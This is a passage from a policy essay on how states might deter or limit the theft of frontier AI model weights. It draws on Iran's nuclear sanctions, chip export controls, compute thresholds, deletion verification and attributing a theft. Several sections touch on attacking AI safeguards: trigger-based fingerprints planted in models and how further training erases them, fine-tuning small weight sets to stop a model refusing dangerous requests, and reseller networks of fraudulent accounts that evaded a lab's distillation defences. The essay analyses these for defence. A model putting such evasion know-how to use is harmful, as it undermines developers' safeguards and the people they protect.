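| Before the deal | nearly 20% | nearly 12 tons, in various forms | 2–3 months |
| 2016 to mid-2019 | 3.67% | at most 300 kg of gas (203 kg of uranium) | about 12 months |
| Late 2020 | 4.5% | 2,443 kg | 3–4 months |
| June 2025 | 60% | 9,875 kg | probably under a week |

By June 2025, Iran held nearly fifty times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent. Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

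On 28 August, Britain, France and Germany began "snapback", a procedure in Security Council Resolution 2231 that restores earlier UN sanctions on Iran unless the Council votes within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto keeping them lifted, so China and Russia, which rejected the move, could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning on 28 September. Negotiators of an AI agreement could copy the procedure if the Council lifted sanctions on a state that had stolen a model.

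### The negotiations of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. After a ceasefire in April, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June. Under it, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive its sanctions without permanently ending them, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Azernews' *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026) adds that Iran would dilute the uranium on its own soil under IAEA supervision. The two sides gave themselves 60 days to reach a full agreement, which might bring a $300 billion reconstruction fund.

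Some relief came almost at once. The US Treasury authorised sales of Iranian oil for 60 days, as the Iranian state television channel Press TV reported in *US Treasury issues waiver for Iranian oil exports under Islamabad MoU* (2026). But fighting resumed on 8 July, and the 60 days passed without a final deal.

In November, Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), citing another broadcaster's unnamed sources, described a proposal to limit enrichment to 3.67 per cent, the cap set in 2015. The next day Iran's security chief repeated that its enriched uranium would not leave the country (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). According to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026), the talks had stalled over the stockpile by 21 November and Trump was considering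 new strikes.

### What sanctions, diplomacy, sabotage and force each did

Sanctions probably gave Iran its main reason to want a deal in 2013, but they did not stop the programme. Iran accepted limits only once the United States agreed that it could keep enriching some uranium. In 2005 Iran had offered European governments a limited programme that would begin with 3,000 centrifuges, and they refused because they wanted no enrichment at all. The 2015 deal allowed 5,060. The years of pressure still achieved something, because the deal's inspections were much stricter and Iran's earlier plan would eventually have expanded well beyond 3,000 centrifuges.

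After 2018 the pressure on Iran was at least as great, but the terms for relief were much worse. The Trump administration first issued twelve demands, including that Iran stop enriching uranium and withdraw from Syria. The president later seemed to ask for much less, according to a commentary from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. Iran could not easily tell what would end the sanctions, and it enriched more uranium.

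Sabotage delayed the programme and sometimes provoked Iran into expanding it. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, is thought to have wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them within months. In November 2020 assassins killed Iran's leading nuclear weapons scientist, and within days parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 per cent. Iran began enriching to 60 per cent less than a week after an explosion at the Natanz enrichment plant, which it blamed on Israel. The return of sanctions therefore cannot explain all of the expansion.

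Military attacks did far more damage than sabotage. Iranian officials say the country has stopped enriching uranium because of the damage, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. But the attacks also ended most inspections. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed on steps to resume them, but Iran took none, declared the arrangement void after snapback, and formally ended it in November. Snapback may have removed a chance of renewed inspections, though perhaps not a very good one.

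Iran's record supports the case for trading relief for limits. Iran kept to the limits while it had relief, and for a year after losing it, while it still hoped that Europe would make up for the American sanctions. But this is evidence from one deal with one country, and the relief was valuable only because the earlier sanctions had hurt Iran.

### Stolen research and smuggled parts

The Mabna Institute case is closer to the theft of a model. On 23 March 2018 the US Justice Department charged nine Iranians connected with the institute, a company that allegedly stole research for the Revolutionary Guards and other customers. The same day the Treasury imposed blocking sanctions on the institute and ten people, under the order that Obama signed in 2015 while trying to deter Chinese hacking.

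According to the indictment, the hackers sent professors emails that appeared to come from colleagues interested in their work. Links in the emails led to fake university login pages, which captured the professors' passwords. Starting in 2013, the hackers targeted more than 100,000 accounts and broke into about 8,000. They took at least 31.5 terabytes of data from 144 American universities and 176 in other countries. That is about eleven times the size of Kimi K3's weights, though a university library account is much easier to break into than a frontier laboratory.

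The group kept targeting universities. In August 2018 the security company Secureworks found more than 300 fake web pages aimed at 76 universities in 14 countries and linked them to the same hackers. It found another campaign against at least 60 universities in the summer of 2019, and the company Malwarebytes reported a further one in October 2020.

These penalties were weak, since hackers who live in Iran and keep no money in the West lose little from an asset freeze. The United States also did not name anything the Iranian government could do about the hackers to have the sanctions lifted. Six weeks after imposing them, it left the nuclear deal, which gave Iran even less reason to restrain the hackers. The case is therefore good evidence that token sanctions fail, but it provides little evidence about whether relief would have worked better.

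Iran's drone makers have also kept producing under sanctions. The Security Council listed Qods Aeronautics, which makes the Mohajer drones, in 2007. Russia's use of Iranian drones in Ukraine from 2022 let investigators take them apart. CNN reported in January 2023 that Ukrainian intelligence had removed 52 components from one Shahed-136. Forty appeared to come from 13 American companies, and the other 12 came from companies in Canada, Switzerland, Japan, Taiwan and China. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined several types of drone and found parts from more than 70 manufacturers in 13 countries and territories. Companies based in the United States had made 82 per cent of the parts.

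The counts show who made the parts but not who sold them. Most were ordinary commercial electronics, which can pass through several distributors before they reach Iran. Equipping a data centre this way would be much harder, because it needs thousands of scarce and expensive chips. But smuggling a few dozen AI chips, enough to run one copy of a stolen model, would be closer in scale to what Iran has done before.

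### Why nobody can verify deletion

If members of an AI agreement offered sanctions relief to a state with a stolen model, the obvious demand in return would be that the state delete it, much as the 2015 nuclear deal had Iran ship out most of its enriched uranium.

Uranium suits such a bargain because inspectors can weigh it, sample it and seal it in containers, and nobody can duplicate it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) notes that inspectors had verified 432.9 of the estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Since the June 2025 attacks, the agency has been unable to say how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is. Furlong's *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'* reports that former officials expect verification to be hard work if inspectors return. But inspectors would at least know roughly how much uranium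 to look for.

There is no such total for a stolen model, because each copy is complete and making another leaves the first unchanged. Cryptographers can, however, prove that a particular device has erased its memory. In 2010 Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described a "proof of secure erasure" for small devices. The inspector sends a device enough random data to fill its entire memory, then asks it to return the data or a code computed from all of it. If the device has no other storage, it can answer correctly only by overwriting whatever it held before. A government could pass this test on every machine in a data centre and still keep a copy of the model on a drive stored elsewhere.

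Iraq's experience shows what can happen when a state cannot prove that it has complied. After Iraq was defeated in 1991, the Security Council made relief from most sanctions depend on Iraq giving up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Inspectors supervised the destruction of most of its chemical weapons. But in the summer of 1991 Iraq had secretly destroyed its biological weapons and its undeclared chemical weapons, and it kept poor records. It lied about its past programmes for years, and inspectors could not confirm how much it had destroyed in secret. The Council lifted the main sanctions only in 2003, after the United States led an invasion that it justified largely by citing weapons that no longer existed.

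Sanctions that end only when a stolen model is gone would have the same flaw, even if the state were honest. Members could not verify the deletion, so they would either keep the sanctions forever or lift them on trust. A state that expects the sanctions to last forever gains nothing by deleting the model.

### What inspectors could check instead

The negotiators of the 2015 deal could not make Iranian engineers forget how to build centrifuges, so they limited how many Iran could run and how much enriched uranium it could keep. Members of an AI agreement could likewise limit the computing power a state can use to run or improve a stolen model, whether or not it still has the file.

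Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips at first, and later adding tamper-resistant mechanisms to them. They would use sales records, power consumption, intelligence and whistleblowers to find undeclared chips. They would ban clusters larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites.

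Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip at a declared site. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, and 100 of them are doing forbidden work. If inspectors choose 300 at random and can always tell what a chip is doing, the chance that they catch at least one offender is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

Random checks at declared sites reveal nothing about undeclared ones. Iran shows how hard it can be to find a site, even one that contains heavy equipment and radioactive material. Iran told the IAEA in June 2025 about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the attacks began on the day inspectors were due to visit. The agency still does not know the plant's exact location, according to the Associated Press article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

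The limit of 16 chips would also fail to cover some uses of a stolen model. Nvidia's H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so 16 of them hold about 2.3 terabytes. A model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes with the common technique of compressing it to half a byte per weight, so it would fit easily. A state could keep one working copy for hacking without exceeding the limit.

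A data centre can also change its use much faster than an enrichment plant. Under the 2015 deal, Iran would have needed about a year to produce material for a bomb, which gave others time to respond. A state that expelled inspectors from a large declared data centre could load a stolen model there within hours. To get close to a year's warning, members would have to cap the total number of chips in the country and supply further computing power from data centres abroad, which they could switch off. Scher and colleagues already suggest rewarding states that join their proposed agreement with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

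Finally, the state may not want anyone to know where its data centres are. In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss further monitoring while Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities, and insisted that the agency keep information about those sites confidential. A list of data centres would be just as useful to an attacker, and the MIRI draft allows military strikes. Members would probably have to promise not to attack declared sites while inspections continued, and convince the state that they would keep that promise.

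### Whether relief rewards theft

Critics object that giving a state sanctions relief in return for restraint encourages others to steal models. The simplest reply is to offer relief only from the sanctions imposed for the theft. Suppose those sanctions cost a state $3 billion before it accepts limits, and the stolen model has brought it $2 billion. Lifting the sanctions stops further losses but does not refund the $3 billion, so the theft has still left the state $1 billion worse off.

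This reply works for a trading country but is weak for Iran, which already faces sanctions over its nuclear work, missiles, support for armed groups and human rights abuses. Further sanctions for stealing a model would add little, so lifting them would offer Iran little. To offer something Iran wanted, members would have to lift older sanctions, and Iran would then profit from the theft. The objection is therefore most serious for the heavily sanctioned states that relief is supposed to influence.

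Members could avoid much of this problem by making the offer before any theft. Any state that accepted chip inspections would get relief and AI services, whether or not it had ever planned to steal a model, and would lose both if it stole one. Some states might still exaggerate the danger they pose to get a better offer.

Members would also have to decide how AI fits into existing disputes. The United States has kept most of its valuable sanctions on Iran for bargaining over uranium and other issues. If it lifted them in return for limits on chips, it would have less to offer for concessions on uranium. AI would probably have to be part of a broader deal, and the 2026 talks have already stalled over the nuclear part.

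### Whether anyone would believe the promise

The 2018 withdrawal made American promises of relief less credible, because Trump reimposed the sanctions while Iran was complying. The 2026 memorandum probably did little to reassure Iran, since it offered waivers that a president could let lapse.

Doubts about how long relief will last greatly reduce its value. After 2015 Iran regained about 1.4 million barrels a day of oil exports. At $45 a barrel, roughly the average price in 2016, those exports were worth $23 billion a year. Ten secure years of such relief would bring in $230 billion. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year, including the first, that the other side ends the relief for good, the expected total is about $175 billion. If the chance is 25 per cent, the expected total falls to about $65 billion. These totals ignore production costs and the lower value of later income.

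Even $65 billion is far more than the $2 billion that a stolen model was worth to the hypothetical country. If members offered relief on that scale, their promise could therefore be worth accepting even if Iran only half believed it. But members almost certainly wouldn't offer that much for limits on AI alone, and a much smaller offer would have to be more credible.

The United States could make its promise harder to break by putting it in a treaty, but a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, which the 2015 deal never had. A more practical method is to release money in instalments, as happened under the interim deal of 2013. Members could release some of the state's frozen money each time inspectors confirmed that its chips remained below the cap. If either side broke the deal, the other would lose at most about one instalment of money or restraint.

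## The case for withholding chips and computing power instead

The effect of withholding computing power, unlike that of threats and offers of relief, does not depend on what the other government believes. A state that steals a frontier model needs chips to run it, so with fewer chips it can do less with the model.

Supporters of this strategy, called denial, accept that some thefts will succeed. They argue that technology sanctions matter most for what happens after a theft, and that members can start withholding chips before any theft occurs and without having to prove one. The strength of this argument depends on how many chips each use of a stolen model requires, which varies enormously from one use to another.

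### The smallest machine that can run a stolen model

A model produces text one token (about three-quarters of a word) at a time. For each token, the chips must reread at least part of the weights, so the weights need to be stored in fast memory attached to the chips. The amount of this memory a model needs usually determines the smallest machine that can run it at a useful speed.

A model with one trillion weights, stored at eight bits (one byte) each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A standard server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory (8 × 141), so the model fits with little room to spare. A model with three trillion weights takes up 3,000 gigabytes and needs three such servers. Developers of closed models generally keep the models' sizes secret, so a thief might need more or fewer servers.

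The largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored is sixteen H100s. They have 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,280 in total, so a stolen trillion-weight model could run on them without breaking the limit. A larger model such as Kimi K3 would be harder to run, because it takes up 1,400 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per weight. Sixteen H200s could hold that copy and are no faster than sixteen H100s, but they have far more than 1,280 gigabytes, and Scher and colleagues define the limit by memory as well as speed. To fit within the limit, Kimi K3 would need still heavier compression, which tends to make a model less accurate.

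The limit does not bind non-members, but it is still informative because Scher and colleagues chose it partly by asking how small a cluster inspectors could hope to find. They think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Small numbers of chips are a similar problem for an embargo, since sixteen fit in two servers.

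No plausible embargo would make it impossible for a state to run a stolen model, because the state could do so even without AI chips. Hobbyists run very large downloadable models from the ordinary memory of a single server, at a few words a second. That is too slow for most purposes, but a patient intelligence service could still study the model or get an occasional answer from it.

### What scarce chips do limit

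An embargo can limit how much work the model does. Much of that work would probably be done by agents, instances of the model that each carry out a long task alone. Several agents can share one copy of the weights, but each needs memory for the text it is working on. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its V3 model uses about 70 kilobytes of this memory per token, so an agent working with 100,000 tokens needs about 7 gigabytes.

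Suppose the stolen model has a trillion weights and uses equally little memory per token. One server with eight H200s has 128 gigabytes left after loading the weights, enough for 18 agents. If the state links a second server to the first, the two can share one copy of the weights, leaving all the added memory for agents. The total rises to about 178, so the second server adds about 160 agents, far more than the first could run alone. Some other designs need more memory. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses about seven times as much per token, and at that rate the single server could run only two agents.

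Processing speed limits the number of agents less than memory does. DeepSeek reported that on one day in early 2025, its models ran on an average of 227 servers with eight chips each. They processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, or about 8,600 output tokens per second for each server. A small cluster would be slower, because DeepSeek gained efficiency by linking many servers, and a frontier model may need more computation per token. But sixteen H100s with one copy of the weights have memory for only about 40 agents. If each agent generates 20 tokens per second, together they need 800 per second, less than a twentieth of what two of DeepSeek's servers produced.

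The table extends this estimate to larger numbers of chips and adds training times. These times are scaled up from the work of Scher and colleagues, who assume that the chips calculate at eight-bit precision and reach half their maximum speed. The figure of 10²³ operations is the MIRI draft's limit for further training of an existing model, and 10²⁶ is a round number for a frontier-scale training run.

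| H100 chips | Agents running at once | Time for 10²³ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40 | 10 weeks | 200 years |
| 758 | 1,900 | 1.5 days | 4.2 years |
| 10,000 | 25,000 | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 250,000 | 17 minutes | 12 days |

These are rough upper limits on what the chips could do, since large clusters never scale perfectly. The first row also overstates what the small cluster could do. Common training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so retraining all of a trillion-weight model takes about 200 H100s. With sixteen, a state could train only a small set of added weights, though that is often enough to adapt a model to a new task or stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

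An embargo that keeps a state to a few dozen chips would leave it with a useful stolen model but almost no prospect of building a successor. The weights would not teach it much about how to build one either. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that they reveal the model's architecture but few of the developer's research methods. The exception is a model that has learned those methods, for example from the developer's internal documents, because the state could ask it about them.

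A state that cannot buy chips also falls behind while it waits. Epoch AI finds that the amount of AI computing capacity added worldwide doubles every nine months, so within two years the rest of the world would be adding more than six times as much per quarter as it does now. But training methods are also improving, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If the state can learn those methods from published research, in two years it will be able to do with a thousand chips what takes nine thousand today.

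How much protection a shortage of chips offers depends on how the thief uses the model. If each attack on a company network succeeds six times out of ten, roughly as in the government tests of closed models, at least one of two independent attempts will succeed 84 per cent of the time, and a cluster of sixteen chips could run both at once. A shortage would therefore hardly protect a particular company that the thief had chosen, but it would protect the thousands of others that the thief did not have enough agents to attack.

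### The American rule of November 2026

The United States has withheld advanced AI chips from China since October 2022, and the newest restriction covers computing power that Chinese companies rent. Such rentals were lawful until recently because the Commerce Department had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent access to the same chips in Malaysia or Thailand.

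A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that opening. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the site will provide more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or a parent company in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Iran or North Korea.

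The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its calculations. An H100 counts for 15,824 units, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. Operators cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work among linked data centres, and it also applies if a site takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Sites that already served them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass chips on. Some American-owned customers are exempt from this requirement.

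The threshold is high for stolen models. By the estimates in the table, 758 H100s could run about 1,900 agents but would need more than four years for a frontier-scale training run. The rule therefore restricts training much more than the use of an existing model.

The rule also removed the export classification for AI model weights. The government had created that classification in January 2025 and announced four months later that it would not enforce it. The department can still restrict particular models, as its June 2026 order to Anthropic showed, but its general rules now control chips but not weights, which is roughly what supporters of denial recommend.

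### What has slowed Moonshot and Z.ai

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that it might slow two Chinese developers. Moonshot normally leaves six months between major models. People familiar with the company expect that to become a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its next model, Kimi K4, would then arrive around the middle of 2027. Its competitor Z.ai missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, which has about three trillion weights. The company then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but one source said the chip rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

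The chip rule may not account for all of this, because American laboratories had been making their models harder to distil at the same time. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* treats the two as a combined pressure, but the timing helps to separate their effects. Z.ai was already behind schedule when the rule was a week old and existing services still had most of their 90 days left, so the rule can explain little of the delay so far. One of Reuters' sources blamed the laboratories' safeguards for part of it. Another said that safeguards had slowed Moonshot too (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

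The effect of the chip rule is still a forecast, and the forecast for Moonshot assumes a complete cut-off. The rule is less strict than that, since data centres may provide computing power below the threshold without a licence and may get licences to provide more. All the sources are anonymous, and people at a company that depends on rented chips may have reasons to exaggerate or play down the damage.

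Moonshot and Z.ai may provide a better test during 2027. Moonshot trains its models on rented chips abroad. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), citing The Information, says Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for Kimi K3. Z.ai has switched on part of its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips. Both companies face the same defences against distillation, so if Moonshot's releases are delayed much longer than Z.ai's, the chip rule will be the more likely cause.

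Only the evidence about chips applies to stolen weights, because safeguards against distillation do not hinder someone who already has them. Moonshot's forecast implies that a chip shortage would slow a thief trying to build a successor to the stolen model.

Both companies are already adapting. Moonshot has begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead, is trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, which it says performs as well as models with two to three trillion. If that is right, a copy would fit on six H200s instead of three full servers. A shortage of chips gives developers a reason to build models that need fewer of them, and thieves would also need fewer chips to run stolen copies.

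### Smuggled, rented and Chinese chips

Critics of withholding chips reply that smugglers get around embargoes, and the figures for China support them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. Trade records also suggest smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Customs figures often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, but this gap is unusually large.

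If one in 40,000 of those smuggled chips reached a thief, the thief would have enough to run a trillion-weight model. A determined state can probably get a few dozen chips through middlemen, as Iran's drone makers do with foreign components, but it may not be able to get ten thousand. Smuggling on China's scale depends on rich technology companies, experienced brokers and close commercial ties with the countries along the route, and most of the states that might steal a model have much less of all three.

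Chinese customers probably got more computing power by renting chips abroad than by smuggling them in. In 2026 they had access to the equivalent of about one million H100s in foreign data centres, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in ServerNews' *China Gets Around US Sanctions Through the Cloud* (2026, in Russian). The forecast for the end of 2027 was 2.8 million, but it was made in October, before the rule. A company can also do both. White House official Michael Kratsios said in July that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's banned GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, according to Stan's *White House* (2026).

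Renting chips is cheap for someone who only wants to run a stolen model. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so four of them can hold a trillion-weight model. Renting four costs about $250,000 a year at the late-November price of $7.19 per chip per hour, and that number of chips is far below the rule's threshold. The main deterrent is that the thief would have to load the stolen file onto rented machines, where their owner or a foreign intelligence service might find it.

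Chinese chips are a weaker substitute for now. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of the largest AI data centres in China and found that it has about 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. They argue that Huawei struggles to catch up in large part because export controls limit both the performance of its chips and the number it can make.

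This is some of the best evidence that denial can work against a capable opponent, at least for large-scale training. It is much weaker evidence that denial can prevent a state from running a stolen model. The Horinger site can supply up to 286 megawatts to its AI equipment, more than 5,000 times what forty H100s draw. Huawei's chips are less efficient, but China could still run a stolen frontier model on a large scale whatever the United States withheld. It could also give a smaller state a few hundred chips with little effect on its own supply.

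Some chips reach China because the United States chooses to allow it. Early in 2026 it decided to permit sales of H200s to approved buyers there, up to a cap. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites an estimate by the think tank CNAS that the cap would allow about 900,000 chips, which is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled through 2025. Actual sales may have been far lower, but a government that allows chip sales to a rival for commercial reasons will have trouble persuading its allies to forgo similar sales to others.

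### Denial without proof or persuasion

Defenders of withholding chips can accept an embargo that lets some chips through. A thief might still run a few dozen agents, as long as the embargo keeps it from running tens of thousands or training a successor model. To do this, members have to stop large shipments, which are much easier to notice than small ones.

These restrictions also do not require anyone to establish who stole what. The November rule applies to companies based on where they are headquartered, so a supplier does not have to ask whether a customer's government has stolen anything. The restrictions limit what a thief can do with a model even if the theft goes undetected, whereas the threatened penalties in the earlier example had only a 21 per cent chance of following a theft.

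Withholding chips also does not depend on the target state changing its mind. A government can cut food rations to pay for a weapons programme, but it cannot run a model without the chips. It can still spend money on smuggled chips, so ordinary financial sanctions may help a little by leaving it less to spend.

Because the restrictions require no proof of theft, they also fall on countries that have stolen nothing, and those countries may retaliate. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures two days before the November rule took effect. The restrictions may also make theft more attractive. If Moonshot and Z.ai release free models less often, a stolen frontier model will stay ahead of the free ones for longer.

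Threatening to withhold AI chips after a theft would not add to deterrence against states like North Korea, which already cannot lawfully buy them, but the existing embargo would still limit what they could do with a stolen model. A theft makes that embargo more valuable, because each chip is more useful to a state that has a frontier model to run on it. The state will also try harder to smuggle chips in, so members would need to step up enforcement after a theft just to keep the embargo as tight as before.

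A shortage of chips could also help deter such a state by reducing what it expects to gain. In the earlier estimate, with China taking part and a 21 per cent chance of punishment, North Korea's expected loss was about $1.3 billion, too little to deter it from stealing a model it values at $2 billion. If the shortage limited it to a few dozen agents and so cut the model's value to $1 billion, the same threat would be just enough. The $1 billion is an invented figure, and the real reduction might be much smaller. North Korea's most profitable use for a stolen model is probably robbing cryptocurrency exchanges, and a few agents may be enough to attack a large one.

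## Whether theft can be proved and pinned on a state

To punish a theft, members have to establish that it happened and who was responsible, whereas they can withhold chips from a country without knowing whether it has stolen anything. The trading-country example assumed a 60 per cent chance that members detect a theft and a 70 per cent chance that they then trace it to the country's government. Together, those figures have to cover the chance of making four findings: that the weights left the laboratory, that a particular model is a copy of them or derives from them, who took them, and whether a government ordered the theft or knowingly used the result.

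Small doubts about each finding add up. If investigators are 90 per cent sure of each finding, assuming the earlier ones are true, they are only 66 per cent sure of all four (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Sometimes a single piece of evidence supports several findings. If an allied spy saw the file arrive on an intelligence service's server, for instance, members would hardly need to test the model.

### From the laboratory to a government

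A laboratory can check for stolen weights in its own records, which can show who opened the file and how much data left the network, but an intruder with administrator privileges may be able to alter them. The thief also takes only a copy, so the laboratory will not find its file missing. The first sign may come from outside, perhaps from a criminal who offers the weights for sale.

Investigators try to identify the thief by comparing the intruder's software, servers and habits with those of earlier operations. If they suspect an employee, they can look at payments and travel. A careful thief can mislead them. In February 2018 hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware that appeared to contain traces of North Korean code. The security company Kaspersky found that somebody had forged one of those traces, and in 2020 the United States charged Russian military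 intelligence officers over the attack. A state that steals a model could likewise try to frame North Korea.

Correctly identifying the thief may not settle the government's role. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state answers for its own agencies, and for private hackers if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if it later adopts their conduct as its own. A state does not answer for private hackers' theft merely because it knew about the theft and did nothing.

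Members could write an easier test into their agreement. They might show the suspected government their evidence and ask it to arrest the thieves and let inspectors see the machines. A refusal would give members a reason to treat the government as a willing holder of the weights, though it would not prove that the government ordered the theft. But a government might refuse because it doesn't trust the inspectors, as Iran did when it feared that information about its nuclear sites would help an attacker.

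### Fingerprints and watermarks

Investigators who obtain the suspect's file can compare it directly with the original. An unaltered copy matches exactly. Further training changes the weights slightly but leaves larger patterns in place. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) calculates characteristic numbers from the weights that control attention, the part of a model that relates words to one another, and reports that these numbers still identify a model's origin after compression and further training. The method requires the suspect's file, and it cannot detect distillation, because a distiller trains its own weights.

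An investigator who can only question the suspect model needs a different kind of fingerprint. Before releasing a model, the laboratory can train it to give a secret response to certain unusual prompts, called triggers. An unrelated model should almost never give that response. In tests on three small downloadable models, *DNF* (2026) reports that every trigger worked at first. After further training on one set of ordinary examples, 62 to 76 per cent still worked, compared with 86 to 91 per cent after training on another set. None of the unrelated models gave the secret response, and only three of 10,000 ordinary prompts set it off.

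A fingerprint that fails a third of the time can still be strong evidence, because investigators can try many triggers. Suppose an unrelated model has a one in 1,000 chance of giving the secret response to any one trigger. If these chance matches are independent, the probability that it gives the secret response to at least six out of ten triggers is far below one in a trillion.

Some fingerprints survive further training much better than others. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that it completely erased one older kind and made another unreliable, while the paper's own method, which teaches the model a body of knowledge instead of fixed responses, held up well. In the tests in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most marked models also kept their fingerprints. But in both papers the inventors tested their own methods, and the further training was fairly mild. An intelligence service with the whole model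 file and plenty of time would probably try harder to remove the fingerprint.

Zhang and colleagues also warn that earlier methods produce false positives and allow somebody to dishonestly claim another developer's model. A laboratory could make its claims more believable by depositing its triggers with a neutral body before any theft. Otherwise, a critic could suspect it of searching afterwards for odd prompts that happened to produce the desired response from the accused model.

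A watermark instead marks a model's output. In one common design, the program that picks each word uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the possible words in half, then slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice this, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. In ordinary text, about half the words are favoured ones. The odds of a 1,000-word passage containing 600 of them by chance are less than one in a billion.

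Watermarks can help to detect distillation. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Tom Sander and colleagues found that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint trace of the watermark, which they could detect even when only 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked. But the program that picks the words adds this kind of watermark, so a thief who runs stolen weights with a different program gets text without it.

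All of these methods require access to the suspect model or to a lot of its output. Anyone can download a published model such as Kimi K3 and test it at length. An intelligence service would run a stolen model on isolated machines, and outsiders would see only the results, such as a convincing email or a new piece of malicious software. These outputs are short and may have been edited, and the thief's program need not mark them. A sudden improvement in the service's hacking might also be due to a better free model. Members would therefore depend on spies, intercepted messages or a defector to connect a secret model to a theft. Fingerprints would mainly help against a company careless enough to release a stolen model.

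### The dispute over Kimi K3

The 2026 dispute over Chinese distillation shows how much public evidence can establish in fairly favourable conditions. The models at issue can be tested, and the accusers have records of their customers' accounts. Nobody in the dispute has alleged a theft of weights.

On 23 February Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, the companies bought access from resellers who spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with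 those of unrelated customers.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration would examine Chinese models for signs of theft (SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). A day later the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, as Stan reported.

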